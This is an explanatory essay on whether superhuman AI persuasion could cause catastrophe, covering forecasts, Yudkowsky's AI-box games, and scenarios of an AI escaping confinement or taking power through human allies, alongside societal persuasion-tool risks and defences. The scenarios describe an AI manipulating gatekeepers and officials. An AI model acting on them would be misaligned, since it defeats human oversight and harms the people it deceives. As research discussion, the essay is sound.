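# Superhuman AI persuasion as a route to catastrophe: the arguments and the evidence

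## What superhuman persuasion means and why it might arrive early

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to use communication to change what people believe, want or do, clearly better than the best human persuaders can. Some people who study or build artificial intelligence expect AI systems to reach that level. Some of them also think such systems could lead to catastrophe: an AI that takes control of society, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, or a public so misled that it can no longer govern itself.

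On 24 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in a post that AI would become superhuman at persuasion "well before" it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that the results could be very strange. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

Altman made two claims here, one about the order in which abilities will arrive and one about the consequences. He gave no argument for either and named no catastrophe. When Fox News asked several commentators about the post the following week, they disagreed about whether AI was already superhumanly persuasive. Aiden Buzzetti, president of the Bull Moose Project, a political group, saw "nothing to it right now". Phil Siegel, who founded a centre for threat simulation, thought that some AI technology had already reached that level.

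Part of the first claim is true almost by definition. General superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Persuasion is part of that work, so such an AI would very probably be better at it than people. But Altman expected superhuman persuasion "well before" general superintelligence, with a period in which AI can persuade people better than any human can while humans are still better at much else.

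Altman returned to the subject two years later in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, transcribed in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He told Cowen that most thinkers on AI safety fear either a bad actor who uses AI to do great harm or a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, that takes over on purpose. Altman found a neglected third possibility, that AI models take over the world by accident, "much scarier and more interesting".

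Altman described a loop in which the whole world talks to one model, people change as they talk to it, and the model keeps learning from the people it has influenced. Along the way it "subtly convinces you of something", with no intention behind it. He distinguished this from cases in which chatbots feed a user's delusions, which he considered real but very rare.

This account relies on the model's reach, where others rely on its eloquence, so it does not require superhuman skill in any single conversation. A model could shift a society by pushing every user in the same direction, even if each push were too slight for the user to notice. Altman did not explain the hardest part, which is how the model would pick up its slant (he said only that it "learned that somehow") and why the slants of competing models would not cancel out. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard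 to persuade and worries less than many of his friends in AI, and Altman answered, "I hope you're right."

Elon Musk also predicted, in a post on 19 October 2026, that "super persuasive super intelligences" would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including him. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) noted that he did not define the term, which is gaming slang for defeating someone with a single blow.

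### Persuasion, manipulation and levels of skill

Researchers use "persuasion" in a narrow and a wide sense. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves it for changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deception. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "persuasion" for both. The arguments about catastrophe need the wide sense, because an AI that talks an engineer into handing over a password has the password whether it lied or told the truth.

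Persuasion in this wide sense means changing what people believe, want or do through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that deceives people or bypasses their judgment. It can work outside a person's awareness, or it can stir up feelings or desires that the person is aware of but that conflict with their considered view. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's own scrutiny, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

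Rational persuasion and manipulation are easy to distinguish in theory but hard to separate in practice, because many ordinary conversations contain some of each. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the research, makes the same point about experiments, where a person or an AI instructed to change someone's opinion will probably use both. A measured shift in opinion therefore does not, by itself, show how much of the change was due to good reasons.

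The other half of the term, "superhuman", needs a scale. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, offers a deliberately crude one with four levels:

- the median human;
- the median professional at the task in question, such as a salesperson making a sale, a marketer, a writer, or a diplomat in a negotiation;
- the peak human, such as a top comedian at comedy, Henry Kissinger or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, or Donald Trump on television and in tweets;
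- the genuinely superhuman, meaningfully better than all of these in several important dimensions.

The best human persuaders are specialists, and nobody expects a great comedian to negotiate a treaty. The top level also requires only a clear lead in several of the things that good persuaders do, not anything like mind control. Linch's many examples include winning an argument with one person, building relationships, capturing attention, moving a mass audience, founding an ideology, and making some subjects unpleasant to think about. A system could be far ahead in one-on-one argument and poor at the rest, so whether Altman's forecast has come true depends on which abilities are measured. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI ahead in experiments, while Linch puts AI's ability across the whole range somewhere between the median human and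 the median professional.

### Why the order of arrival matters

If general superintelligence came first, persuasion would be one of its many powers. An AI that can plan, invent and hack better than anyone may have little need to persuade people, and defences against persuasion alone would not achieve much.

If persuasion comes first, the AI still depends on people for electricity, money, computer chips and physical work, but it can persuade them to provide these. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes the same worry that an AI that cannot yet act in the world for itself could talk people into acting for it. The AI also need not have any aims. A company or government that owned such a system could use it to persuade voters, officials or rivals, even while it was less capable than them in most other respects.

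The timing also matters because decisions about how fast to build more powerful AI, and under what rules, would fall in the same period. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, fears that people who have come to believe false things will handle the transition to more powerful AI worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave reasons in 2020 to expect persuasive technology early.

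It would also be reassuring in some ways if superhuman persuasion arrived before other superhuman abilities. A system that is brilliant at persuasion but poor at planning may not know what to persuade people of, or in what order. It would need a human strategist, or a lot of luck, to turn influence into control. People would also have time to notice what was happening and react, which they might not have against a system that surpassed them at everything.

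Superhuman persuasion could lead to catastrophe by two routes. In the first, an AI with its own aims gains power by persuading people to give it access, resources or protection until they can no longer take back control. In the second, governments, companies and movements use persuasive systems on one another and on the public, or the systems shift opinion without anyone intending it, as in Altman's loop, and society loses its ability to see and correct its mistakes. This second route doesn't require an AI that seeks power. Linch names both routes and considers takeover only one of the ways superhuman persuasion could be catastrophic.

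### Is there room above the best humans?

Both routes become much less likely if the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. For some skills that limit is low. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. In chess the limit turned out to be far above the level of the human world champion.

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that persuasion has a high ceiling even without deception. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to convince them that it is in their interest, which is easiest when it is true, because the persuader can then show them honest evidence. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the other person, and at demonstrating the benefit. Rational persuasion of this kind sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, since deception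 could only add to it.

Binder compares a persuader at the centre of a network to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and profits from the small difference between the two prices. Everyone who deals with the market maker gains something. Similarly, the persuader can learn what each member of the network wants, arrange exchanges among them, and gain influence in return.

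His example is Lyndon Johnson in the US Senate of the 1950s, as described in Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*. The post of Democratic leader carried almost no formal authority, and its two previous holders had lost their Senate seats. The Senate assigned committee places largely by seniority, so many senators sat on committees they did not much want. Johnson treated all 203 committee places as potential trades and persuaded senators to swap. They got places they valued more and knew they owed them to Johnson. He traded votes, campaign money and local projects in the same way. Many of the senators disliked and distrusted him, so charm is unlikely to explain his success.

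The number of possible deals grows much faster than the number of people. The Senate had 96 members when Johnson became leader, which makes 4,560 possible pairs. A million people make about 500 billion pairs, not counting exchanges among three or more parties. No human could search through that many, but an AI that knew what each person wanted might. Binder adds that the AI could often solve a person's problem directly, without finding them a trading partner.

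Honest deals can still end badly. Each person gains from their own bargain, even if all of them would prefer that the AI not become so powerful. Someone who refuses gives up that gain and does almost nothing to stop the others from accepting. Binder considers whether competing AIs would keep one another's share small. He doubts the competition would stay even, because a slightly better broker could use its gains to improve further.

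It is unclear how much of Johnson's influence came from persuasion, because his position also let him hand out seats. An AI with no resources, no network and little knowledge of the person it was talking to would lack most of what made him effective. Binder's argument is strong for systems that millions of people already consult about their work and lives, but much weaker for a system that can rely only on what it says.

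Evolution gives a reason to think that the limit of persuasion is not far above human ability, or at least that machines will reach it late. For a very long time, people's skill at talking others into an alliance, a marriage or a fight affected how many children they had, while skill at proving theorems did not. Human brains should therefore be much closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, and machines should overtake people in mathematics and programming first. Selection also acted on listeners, because those who were too easily persuaded fared badly.

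Persuasion also seems harder to train than mathematics or programming. A computer can check a proof or a program as often as the developer likes. A model learning persuasion by practice needs people to practise on, and the effect may take weeks to show. Developers could let it practise on other AIs, but what persuades an AI may not persuade a person.

The evidence so far supports the part of the argument about mathematics. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) points to an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. This result is consistent with Altman's view, since he compared persuasion with general intelligence and made no forecast about mathematics. Machines could overtake people first in mathematics, then in persuasion, and later in everything else.

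The argument is weaker as a claim about the ceiling on persuasion. Natural selection shaped people to persuade a small circle of acquaintances face to face, not to read everything a stranger has written or hold a million private conversations at once with a different case for each listener. AI also has more people to practise on than it might seem. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts ChatGPT's traffic at a few hundred million conversations a day, and raises the question of how efficient a learner would have to be to get something useful from them.

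Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the most specific prediction of a low ceiling in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to leave humans far behind in few real-world tasks, as it did in chess. They argue that many other tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion, have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove because the outcome is partly random, and that humans already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". They appear not to have revised this prediction since.

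The condition about self-interest matters most, but Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety tests tend to ignore it. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Neither result is much evidence of whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

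The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to think humans have already reached that limit. The most gifted person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most gifted in a city of a million. A villager who had never left home could not have predicted someone like Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, and today's observers may be in the same position. This is a fair reason to doubt that anyone has seen the maximum of persuasive ability, but it doesn't show how much higher the maximum is. The remaining gains could be small, as they are in sprinting, where records keep falling but only by hundredths of a second.

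*AI is not normal technology* goes further and argues that events are already falsifying the prediction. Part of its evidence is a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, out-argued humans in most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about them. Changing a stated opinion requires no sacrifice from the listener, so that result does not test the prediction. The paper's other evidence is more relevant. It cites several suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly after encouragement from a companion chatbot. These people acted against their own interest, but it is hard to know how much the chatbots contributed, and the cases include no comparison with what a trained human could have done.

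Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their prediction is not yet precise, because they have not decided how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience. That allowance could be large. A machine that never tires and costs almost nothing can talk to the same person every day for a year, and it may persuade them after a more skilled human would have given up.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also limited to persuasion against a person's own interest. The deals in Binder's account serve the interest of everyone who accepts one, so an AI could gain a great deal of power by offering them even if the prediction is entirely right.

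## The argument that an AI could take power by persuading people

By 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing that an AI could gain power by persuading people. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People often told him that a dangerous AI could do no harm if its makers kept it on a sealed computer and only talked to it. He replied that it would persuade them to let it out.

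His answer, like later versions of the argument, has four premises:

1. An AI that can communicate with people can influence what they do.
2. If people cannot imagine an argument that would convince them, that does not show that none exists.
3. A mind well above human level could find such an argument.
4. The people it convinces can give it what it lacks, such as access, money or authority.

The argument also assumes that the AI has aims of its own, and that these conflict with what the people around it want.

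Few people dispute that an AI can influence the people it talks to. An AI that produced no output would be safe, but nobody would have a reason to build it.

The premise about imagination is a reply to people who feel sure that nothing could persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky compares thinking of an argument to running a search. Someone who can't think of anything that would change their mind has searched and found nothing, but a better search might succeed. This is a good reason not to feel certain, but it is no evidence that a winning argument exists for every person and every request. A listener who has decided to refuse whatever they hear can turn down an argument without finding its flaw.

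To support the premise that a superhuman mind could succeed, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that computers usually go far past human ability once people automate a task. In the board game Go, for example, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. However, persuasion lacks the exact rules and final score that every game of Go has.

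*Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that great intelligence may not be enough if the AI can act only through one narrow channel. A chess program far better than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces. Similarly, an AI that had 500 words to persuade someone to kill their grandmother would probably fail. The post still allows for an AI as effective as a charismatic leader who could tailor the message to each follower or be in a great many places at once.

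How much the AI gains depends on whom it convinces. A technician might connect it to the internet, while a head of government could give it control of an army. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" as one of six superpowers that a superintelligent AI might have. He thought an AI could use it to escape confinement, recruit human supporters and steer governments.

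### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, describes a typical version of the dispute. One person trusts a sealed computer to contain an AI. They cannot imagine anything that even a far superhuman AI could say to change their mind, and insist, "I can always just say no." The other person suggests that they test this.

In the game, one person plays the confined AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. They talk by text in a private chat channel. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and promised to pay him $10 if Russell kept him in the box. Russell let him out. David McFadzean knew about that result and still thought nothing could persuade him. He played Yudkowsky for $20 in July 2002 and also let him out.

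For these two games the players had agreed on little more than secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards, as a guide for anyone who wanted to try it. The main ones are:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any way, including flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and willingly releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count.
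- The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story but may not offer the other player real money or any other real inducement.
- The AI player decides how events in the story turn out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has supplied one. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree.

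Yudkowsky insisted on secrecy because he did not want people to read the conversation and say they would have answered differently. He has said only that he used no special trick and did not bribe anyone.

People then offered him much larger sums, such as $5,000, if he could get them to release him. He recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he checked they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, which left him with three wins in five games. He then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

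### How much the games prove

The first two games rebut the claim that prompted them. Both gatekeepers had said they could not imagine being persuaded and were free to type "no" for two hours, yet they gave in to an ordinary human. Even one such case shows that people can be wrong about how well they would resist persuasion.

The games are weak evidence of how often a real AI would get out. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal". There were five games, and the players had volunteered. Nobody outside the games has read the transcripts, so outsiders cannot judge whether what worked on a player would also work on someone guarding a real AI. The gatekeeper also could not wait until the next day to decide or ask a colleague, two of the most ordinary defences against a persuasive stranger.

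The gatekeepers in the first two games also had little to lose by letting the AI out, only $10 or $20 and some pride. The later gatekeepers stood to lose thousands of dollars, and two of the three held out. Three games are too few to show that the money made the difference, but people tend to be more careful when more is at stake, and a great deal would be at stake in releasing a dangerous AI. A real gatekeeper's job would be harder in other ways, since the conversation might go on for months.

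Other people have played the game with mixed results. Tuxedage, a user of the forum LessWrong, lost a game in January 2013. That September he won two, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and described them in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He lost his next two games later that month. He advises people never to play against a friend, partly because a friend knows which arguments will work on them and because they will feel more sympathy for a friend. The two players in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* lived together. They communicated only by text from separate rooms, but the AI player knew the gatekeeper far better than a stranger would have.

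Justin Corwin ran the largest series, with 26 games. He approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had volunteered, so Corwin's should be less skewed toward people with strong views about the game. He also set no time limit, which probably helped the AI player. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on LessWrong, Corwin and Yudkowsky both got out on "many—but not all" occasions. The page gives no tally for Corwin, so his games add little to an estimate of the success rate.

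The usual reply to these doubts is that the AI player was only human. If a person can sometimes win in two hours with no real rewards to offer, a superintelligence should win more often. This is reasonable if a real AI's guard would be in roughly the gatekeeper's position, but less convincing if the guard has colleagues, has time to think and can't open the box alone, because those conditions could stop even a much more persuasive speaker.

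### One gatekeeper or many

Yudkowsky suggested harder versions of the game, with a committee of gatekeepers, but he reports no trials of them.

An AI's chance of getting what it wants through persuasion depends on whether it needs everyone's agreement or only one person's, as well as on its skill. Suppose it has a 5% chance of convincing any one person, and each person decides independently. If it needs all three members of a committee to agree, its chance is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. If instead any one of fifty people could give it what it wants without asking anyone else, the chance that all fifty refuse is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the AI has about a 92% chance of convincing at least one.

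An organisation can therefore make itself much harder to persuade without making any of its employees harder to persuade. In a prison, for example, if a prisoner talks a guard into helping him escape, the guard still has to get him past other guards. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a games forum, Byzantine Laser proposed the same arrangement for AI, in which people who have little or no contact with the AI control its links to the outside world.

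People do not always decide independently, which can help the AI. The first committee member it convinces may start arguing on its behalf. If that raised its chance with each of the other two from 5% to 50%, its chance of convincing all three would be 1.25%, a hundred times higher than if they decided independently. An AI that talked to the members separately could also tell each of them that the others had already agreed. Linch counts this as a form of persuasion and gives the example of convincing people that all the other generals support a coup, a belief that can be self-fulfilling. If all three members ask the same AI for advice, they may also all make the same mistake.

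People can also warn one another. If the AI approaches the fifty people one at a time, and one in ten of those who refuse reports the attempt, each approach has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 9.5% chance of raising the alarm. The AI's chance of convincing someone before anyone reports it is then only about one in three, compared with 92% if nobody reports it. This depends on whether people recognise the approach as something to report. They probably would if an AI asked for a password, but probably not if it gave them advice that seemed sensible.

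### An AI that needs allies

AI companies connected their systems to the internet and offered them to the public instead of isolating them, so the modern version of the argument is about an AI that is already in use and needs people to act for it.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* (2026) makes this case with modest assumptions about the AI's skill. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each gained control of a country by influencing people, so doing so is clearly possible. An AI could back one ambitious person or, more realistically, many, and put more effort into those who made progress. Most would fail, as most would-be dictators do, but the AI would need only one or a few to succeed. Once in power, its ally could have the factories, weapons and surveillance systems it needed built, until the AI no longer depended on people.

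The AI might not need control of a country. According to the post, the heads of AI companies are the most obvious targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone, tend to favour what they helped to create. A company under an AI's influence could hide spyware in the code its models write for customers around the world, and could reach nearly a billion people through its chatbots. A commenter on the post imagines a smaller scheme, in which an AI wins the affection of five fairly capable people with different skills and gets them to work together. They would trust one another because they all trusted the AI.

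The people an AI would need to persuade may have good reasons to trust it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that relying on an AI adviser will usually be in a person's interest, so the hard part will be noticing the few occasions when its advice is slanted. Someone who checks all of the advice will work more slowly and may lose out to a rival who doesn't. The AI could also influence the person's allies, constituents and social media, so that the people they would normally ask for a second opinion had heard the same thing.

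Linch argued in December 2026 that superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Many people who work on AI safety track persuasion as one ability among many, but Linch thinks it is among the most important. Linch's definition of persuasion excludes crude threats and simple payments, though a real AI could use both. An AI that can pay people has an easier path to power than Linch assumes, but also less need to persuade anyone.

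### Would people push back?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* discusses a friend's objection that a society can't be taken over as suddenly as a computer can be hacked. The friend argued that people notice when something strange is happening and adapt, and that anyone who seeks power has to compete with everyone else who wants it. The post replies that this resistance has failed before, especially in times of crisis. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. It might not have to wait long if AI itself caused mass unemployment.

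The historical examples show that a single person can take over a state, but coalitions of other states brought down Napoleon and Hitler within about fifteen years of their taking power. The post considers such limits unimportant because a dictator has enough power to build what the AI needs, just as Stalin was able to get the atomic bomb. That may be true if the AI needs only a few years and other countries do not realise what it is building. But the AI's opponents would probably have capable AI systems of their own, which weakens the comparison with leaders like Lenin.

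Another objection is that mass manipulation is hard, even for people with a gift for it. Napoleon's soldiers followed a man they had seen win battles. An AI that exists only as text or video has no such record and no physical presence. If it relies on a human front man, his followers may be loyal to him rather than to the AI. An AI would also find it even harder to practice on whole movements than in single conversations. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that even religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and official adoption, not by converting adults one at a time.

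The post answers that some people are easy to influence, and cites users who have damaged their own lives after long involvement with a chatbot. It predicts that smarter models will affect more people, including those who are mentally well. That prediction is a guess, and deluded people may not be useful allies in a project that needs patience and secrecy. The better answer is that the AI may not need a mass following if it can convince a few people in the right positions. But a chief executive who ordered engineers to put spyware in a product would need many of them to obey without anyone revealing the plan. An AI that recruits only a few people therefore needs them to have enough power to act alone, and well-run organisations try not to give anyone that much.

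Even if the AI succeeds, it is not obvious what it gains while it still needs people to build robots, run power stations or do advanced research. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks how the result would differ from a chief executive imposing a set of values on everyone. Another replies that the AI would convince people it was safe, speed up the introduction of robots that could run the economy without people, and then take over.

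This plan is slow, so the AI would have to keep its supporters for years, during which they could see how things were going and might change their minds. The plan's large advantage is that companies already want to build such robots for commercial reasons. The AI would only have to persuade people not to stop a project already under way, which is usually easier than persuading them to start a strange new one.

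How long an AI would depend on people in this way is uncertain. Linch wrote most of the December article before METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards treating a pause in AI development as the more urgent priority. Once AI research is fully automated, an AI might have little need to persuade anyone. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* presents its scenario of an AI acting through human proxies as proof that a takeover is possible, and predicts that a superintelligence would find a much quicker method.

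## The argument that persuasion tools could damage society without an AI seeking power

In the takeover argument, an AI persuades people for its own ends. AI that merely helps people persuade one another could also do great harm, as Kokotajlo argued in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He used "persuasion tool" for technology that helps its user change other people's beliefs or actions, whether or not it has aims of its own. His argument has five steps:

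1. Persuasion tools improve faster than people's defences against them.
2. Some groups have better tools than others.
3. Followers of religions, political movements and other ideologies use the tools to keep their members loyal and win new ones.
4. A few strong ideologies crowd out the rest.
5. Conflict between them grows, and society gets worse at noticing and solving its problems, including how to build AI safely.

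Kokotajlo called this an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes the end or permanent ruin of civilization more likely without directly causing it.

In the post, which he labelled speculation, he expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so that society's collective reasoning would get worse, but not massively. He thought AI-powered propaganda was unlikely to drive the world insane, though he had not ruled out more extreme outcomes. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

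He still thought it worth studying because even a small decline would matter during the transition to more powerful AI, much the same reason Linch later gave. He also thought it would be almost as bad if only the people working on AI risk, or the officials they hoped to influence, began to reason badly.

### Tools and defences

Kokotajlo described six kinds of tool. Analyzers test messages on an audience to see which work. Feeders, such as search engines and news feeds, choose what people see. Chatbots talk to the target directly, while coaches advise a human persuader on what to say next. He also imagined drugs that make people more suggestible and messages that make an AI change sides. An attacker could find such messages by experimenting on a stolen copy of the AI. Analyzers and feeders were already common in 2020. Chatbots were not yet good, but he thought they might become so.

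He had several reasons to expect powerful persuasion tools before general intelligence. Persuasion does not require general intelligence, since even a chatbot too stupid to hold a good conversation might predict a listener's reactions well enough to coach someone in persuading them. Persuasion can also still improve, because many strategies work only after somebody has tuned them to a particular kind of listener, and no human has the data or time to do that. In his invented example, a system that has learned from millions of conversations finds a sequence of moves that wins over about half of certain listeners, compared with one in ten otherwise.

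AI also gets faster feedback. Earlier propagandists learned slowly, if at all, from noisy signs of what had worked, while an AI system can learn constantly from a whole population. Kokotajlo was comparing AI with human propagandists, not with AI's other skills, so this is compatible with persuasion being harder to practise than mathematics.

*Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 post on the same danger, estimates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice conversations with people paid $20 an hour. But the views people report straight after a conversation may not last or affect what they do, so developers would need slower follow-up surveys to train a system that changes behaviour.

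The post gives a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Persuasion counts as highly competent if about half of people, after a warning that the AI might lie, would still come to trust it above other sources for at least a few days. The post also gives a 30% chance of a companion with about as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and a 30% chance of an assistant that people trust for advice over their friends. It calls all these numbers "very made-up".

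The first step also depends on what defences people have. A commenter asked Kokotajlo about this and could think of only two lasting defences. People could build AIs that can tell correct arguments from merely persuasive ones, or they could cut themselves off from everyone except trusted people and AIs. Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run. As nearer-term defences, he mentioned Wikipedia, the searchable record of old conversations online, and debate, though he was not confident that debate would work.

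Researchers have since tried simpler defences. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two experiments with 3,208 people that short warnings reduced how far an AI moved people's political attitudes and beliefs. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues used 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to map the persuasion strategies that recur in false claims, then taught people those strategies. The lessons could improve people's judgement of claims they knew little about.

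These results show that simple defences can help, but not that they will keep working as persuaders adapt. A persuader with fast feedback could test messages on people who have had the warning or the lesson to find what still works on them.

### What a 10% advantage is worth

Kokotajlo argued that a persuasion tool could matter a great deal without being very powerful. He thought it would be "a big deal" if an analyzer made an ideology's messages spread 10% better.

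Suppose two messages start with equal audiences, and one spreads 10% better in each round of sharing. After 10 rounds, its audience is about 2.6 times as large as the other's (1.1^10), and after 25 rounds it is about 10.8 times as large. With the same advantage, a message that started with 1% of a shared audience would have about 10% of it after 25 rounds and slightly more than half after 50.

The advantage disappears if the rival has the same tool from the start. If the rival gets it after 10 rounds, the first message keeps its 2.6-fold lead, but the lead stops growing. The argument therefore relies heavily on the second step, that some groups have better tools. Kokotajlo expected this because large ideologies have more money and data, and because the tools improve with use. A company that sold the same model to every side would reduce the difference between their tools, unless it kept a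 better model for itself.

The length of a round matters too. People can pass on a joke 25 times in a day, but a religion that spreads mainly from parents to children would need about 600 years for 25 rounds. A 10% advantage is also unlikely to last, since audiences tire of a technique and rivals copy it. The calculation shows why a small advantage can matter, but it does not predict how far any ideology will spread.

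### Fewer ideologies or stickier ones

A commenter suggested that ideologies might become "stickier" rather than fewer, making their followers harder to persuade of anything else. Reasonable debate would become harder and there would be fewer sources that all sides trusted, much as distrust of public health advice led some people to refuse masks and vaccines during the Covid pandemic. Kokotajlo called this a good point and said he was perhaps wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies.

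The same commenter asked why the post's full title included the words "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" when the post described people gaining power over other people. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Kokotajlo replied that the wording "was a mistake in retrospect", but he did not give up the idea entirely. He imagined people who, as a joke, use a tool to persuade themselves to fill the world with paperclips, then keep using it so that they never change their minds. They would do all the planning and fighting, but for an inhuman goal that the tool had given them. He thought this very unrealistic, but expected many people to use such tools to strengthen their existing beliefs. Since nobody's beliefs are entirely true, they would be locking in their own mistakes.

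Another commenter thought the argument was not really about AI, because some values are easier to spread than others, and any large change in how people argue, including better education, alters which ones win. The commenter also argued that nobody could make paperclips a popular value, because rivals would offer something more attractive. Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips but saw no reason to expect the most attractive values to be good.

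*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why cheap persuasion might not unite people behind a few ideologies. In its model, a ruling elite needs majority support for one of two policies and can pay to shift public opinion, with large shifts costing disproportionately more than small ones. The elite does not know which policy it will want next, so it gains from keeping the public almost evenly divided. If 80% of people support a policy, the elite must move 30% of the public to get the opposite one, but if 52% support it, moving 2% is enough. The elite therefore never moves the public further from an even split, and cheaper persuasion lets it bring the public to that split sooner.

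The result can change when two opposed elites take turns in power. An evenly divided public is easy for the next government to win over, so each side also has a reason to build a majority so large that its rival would not pay to reverse it. Suppose that 70% of people support a policy. If the rival would pay to move at most 15% of the public, support would stay at 55% or more. If persuasion becomes so cheap that the rival would pay to move 25%, support could fall to 45%. Cheap persuasion can therefore make public opinion easier to reverse if both sides have it. Kunievsky assumes that elites can shift opinion and asks what they would do with that power, so the model is not evidence that they have it.

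### Whether the truth would win

If every side had excellent tools for making its case, the side that was right might win more often. Kokotajlo thought this possible but not probable, because he believed two decades of widespread internet use had not had that effect. He said people might be able to bring it about in some fields by setting the rules of debate.

A commenter replied that societies had eventually absorbed earlier media. The commenter argued that a few political groups control a new medium at first, then others join, and the resulting debate favours the truth because people want to know it. Kokotajlo answered that people blame the printing press for helping to cause Europe's religious wars, and radio for helping fascism and communism. He agreed that science, business and sports betting reward people for being right, but did not think religion and politics do. He also did not expect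 more reasonable voices to join social media later, since almost everyone was already on it.

Both could be right about the printing press. Europe did absorb it, but the Thirty Years' War ended almost two centuries after Gutenberg began printing. If powerful AI arrives within a few years of powerful persuasion tools, a recovery that takes generations would come too late to help people make the important decisions.

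The evidence that the internet has made public reasoning worse is weak. Kokotajlo offered the claim as his impression, and *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that social media probably does not increase polarization and that most past fears of this kind seem to have been wrong. Truth also has an advantage when listeners can check a claim themselves, as with a weather forecast, though the advantage is much smaller in disputes about values or about events that few people saw.

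### Whether people are that easy to persuade

Kokotajlo said that if he studied the subject further, he would read *Not Born Yesterday*, by the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. Mercier (2020) argues that people are good at deciding whom to trust and that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail.

Mercier argues from evolution that if listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. People can safely learn so much from one another only because they check what they hear against what they already know and against the speaker's record. He thinks that people today more often reject true information than accept false information. Nearly everyone who refuses vaccines, for example, has heard the correct account somewhere.

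In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Mercier said he was not worried about AI persuasion, though he added that he knew little about language models. He argued that a thousand more articles would change almost nothing, because attention is scarce and the internet already holds far more than anyone could read. He estimated that fake news makes up at most 2% or 3% of the information on social networks, and said that most of its readers are political extremists who already agree with it. He also said that journalists and other honest people can use the same tools.

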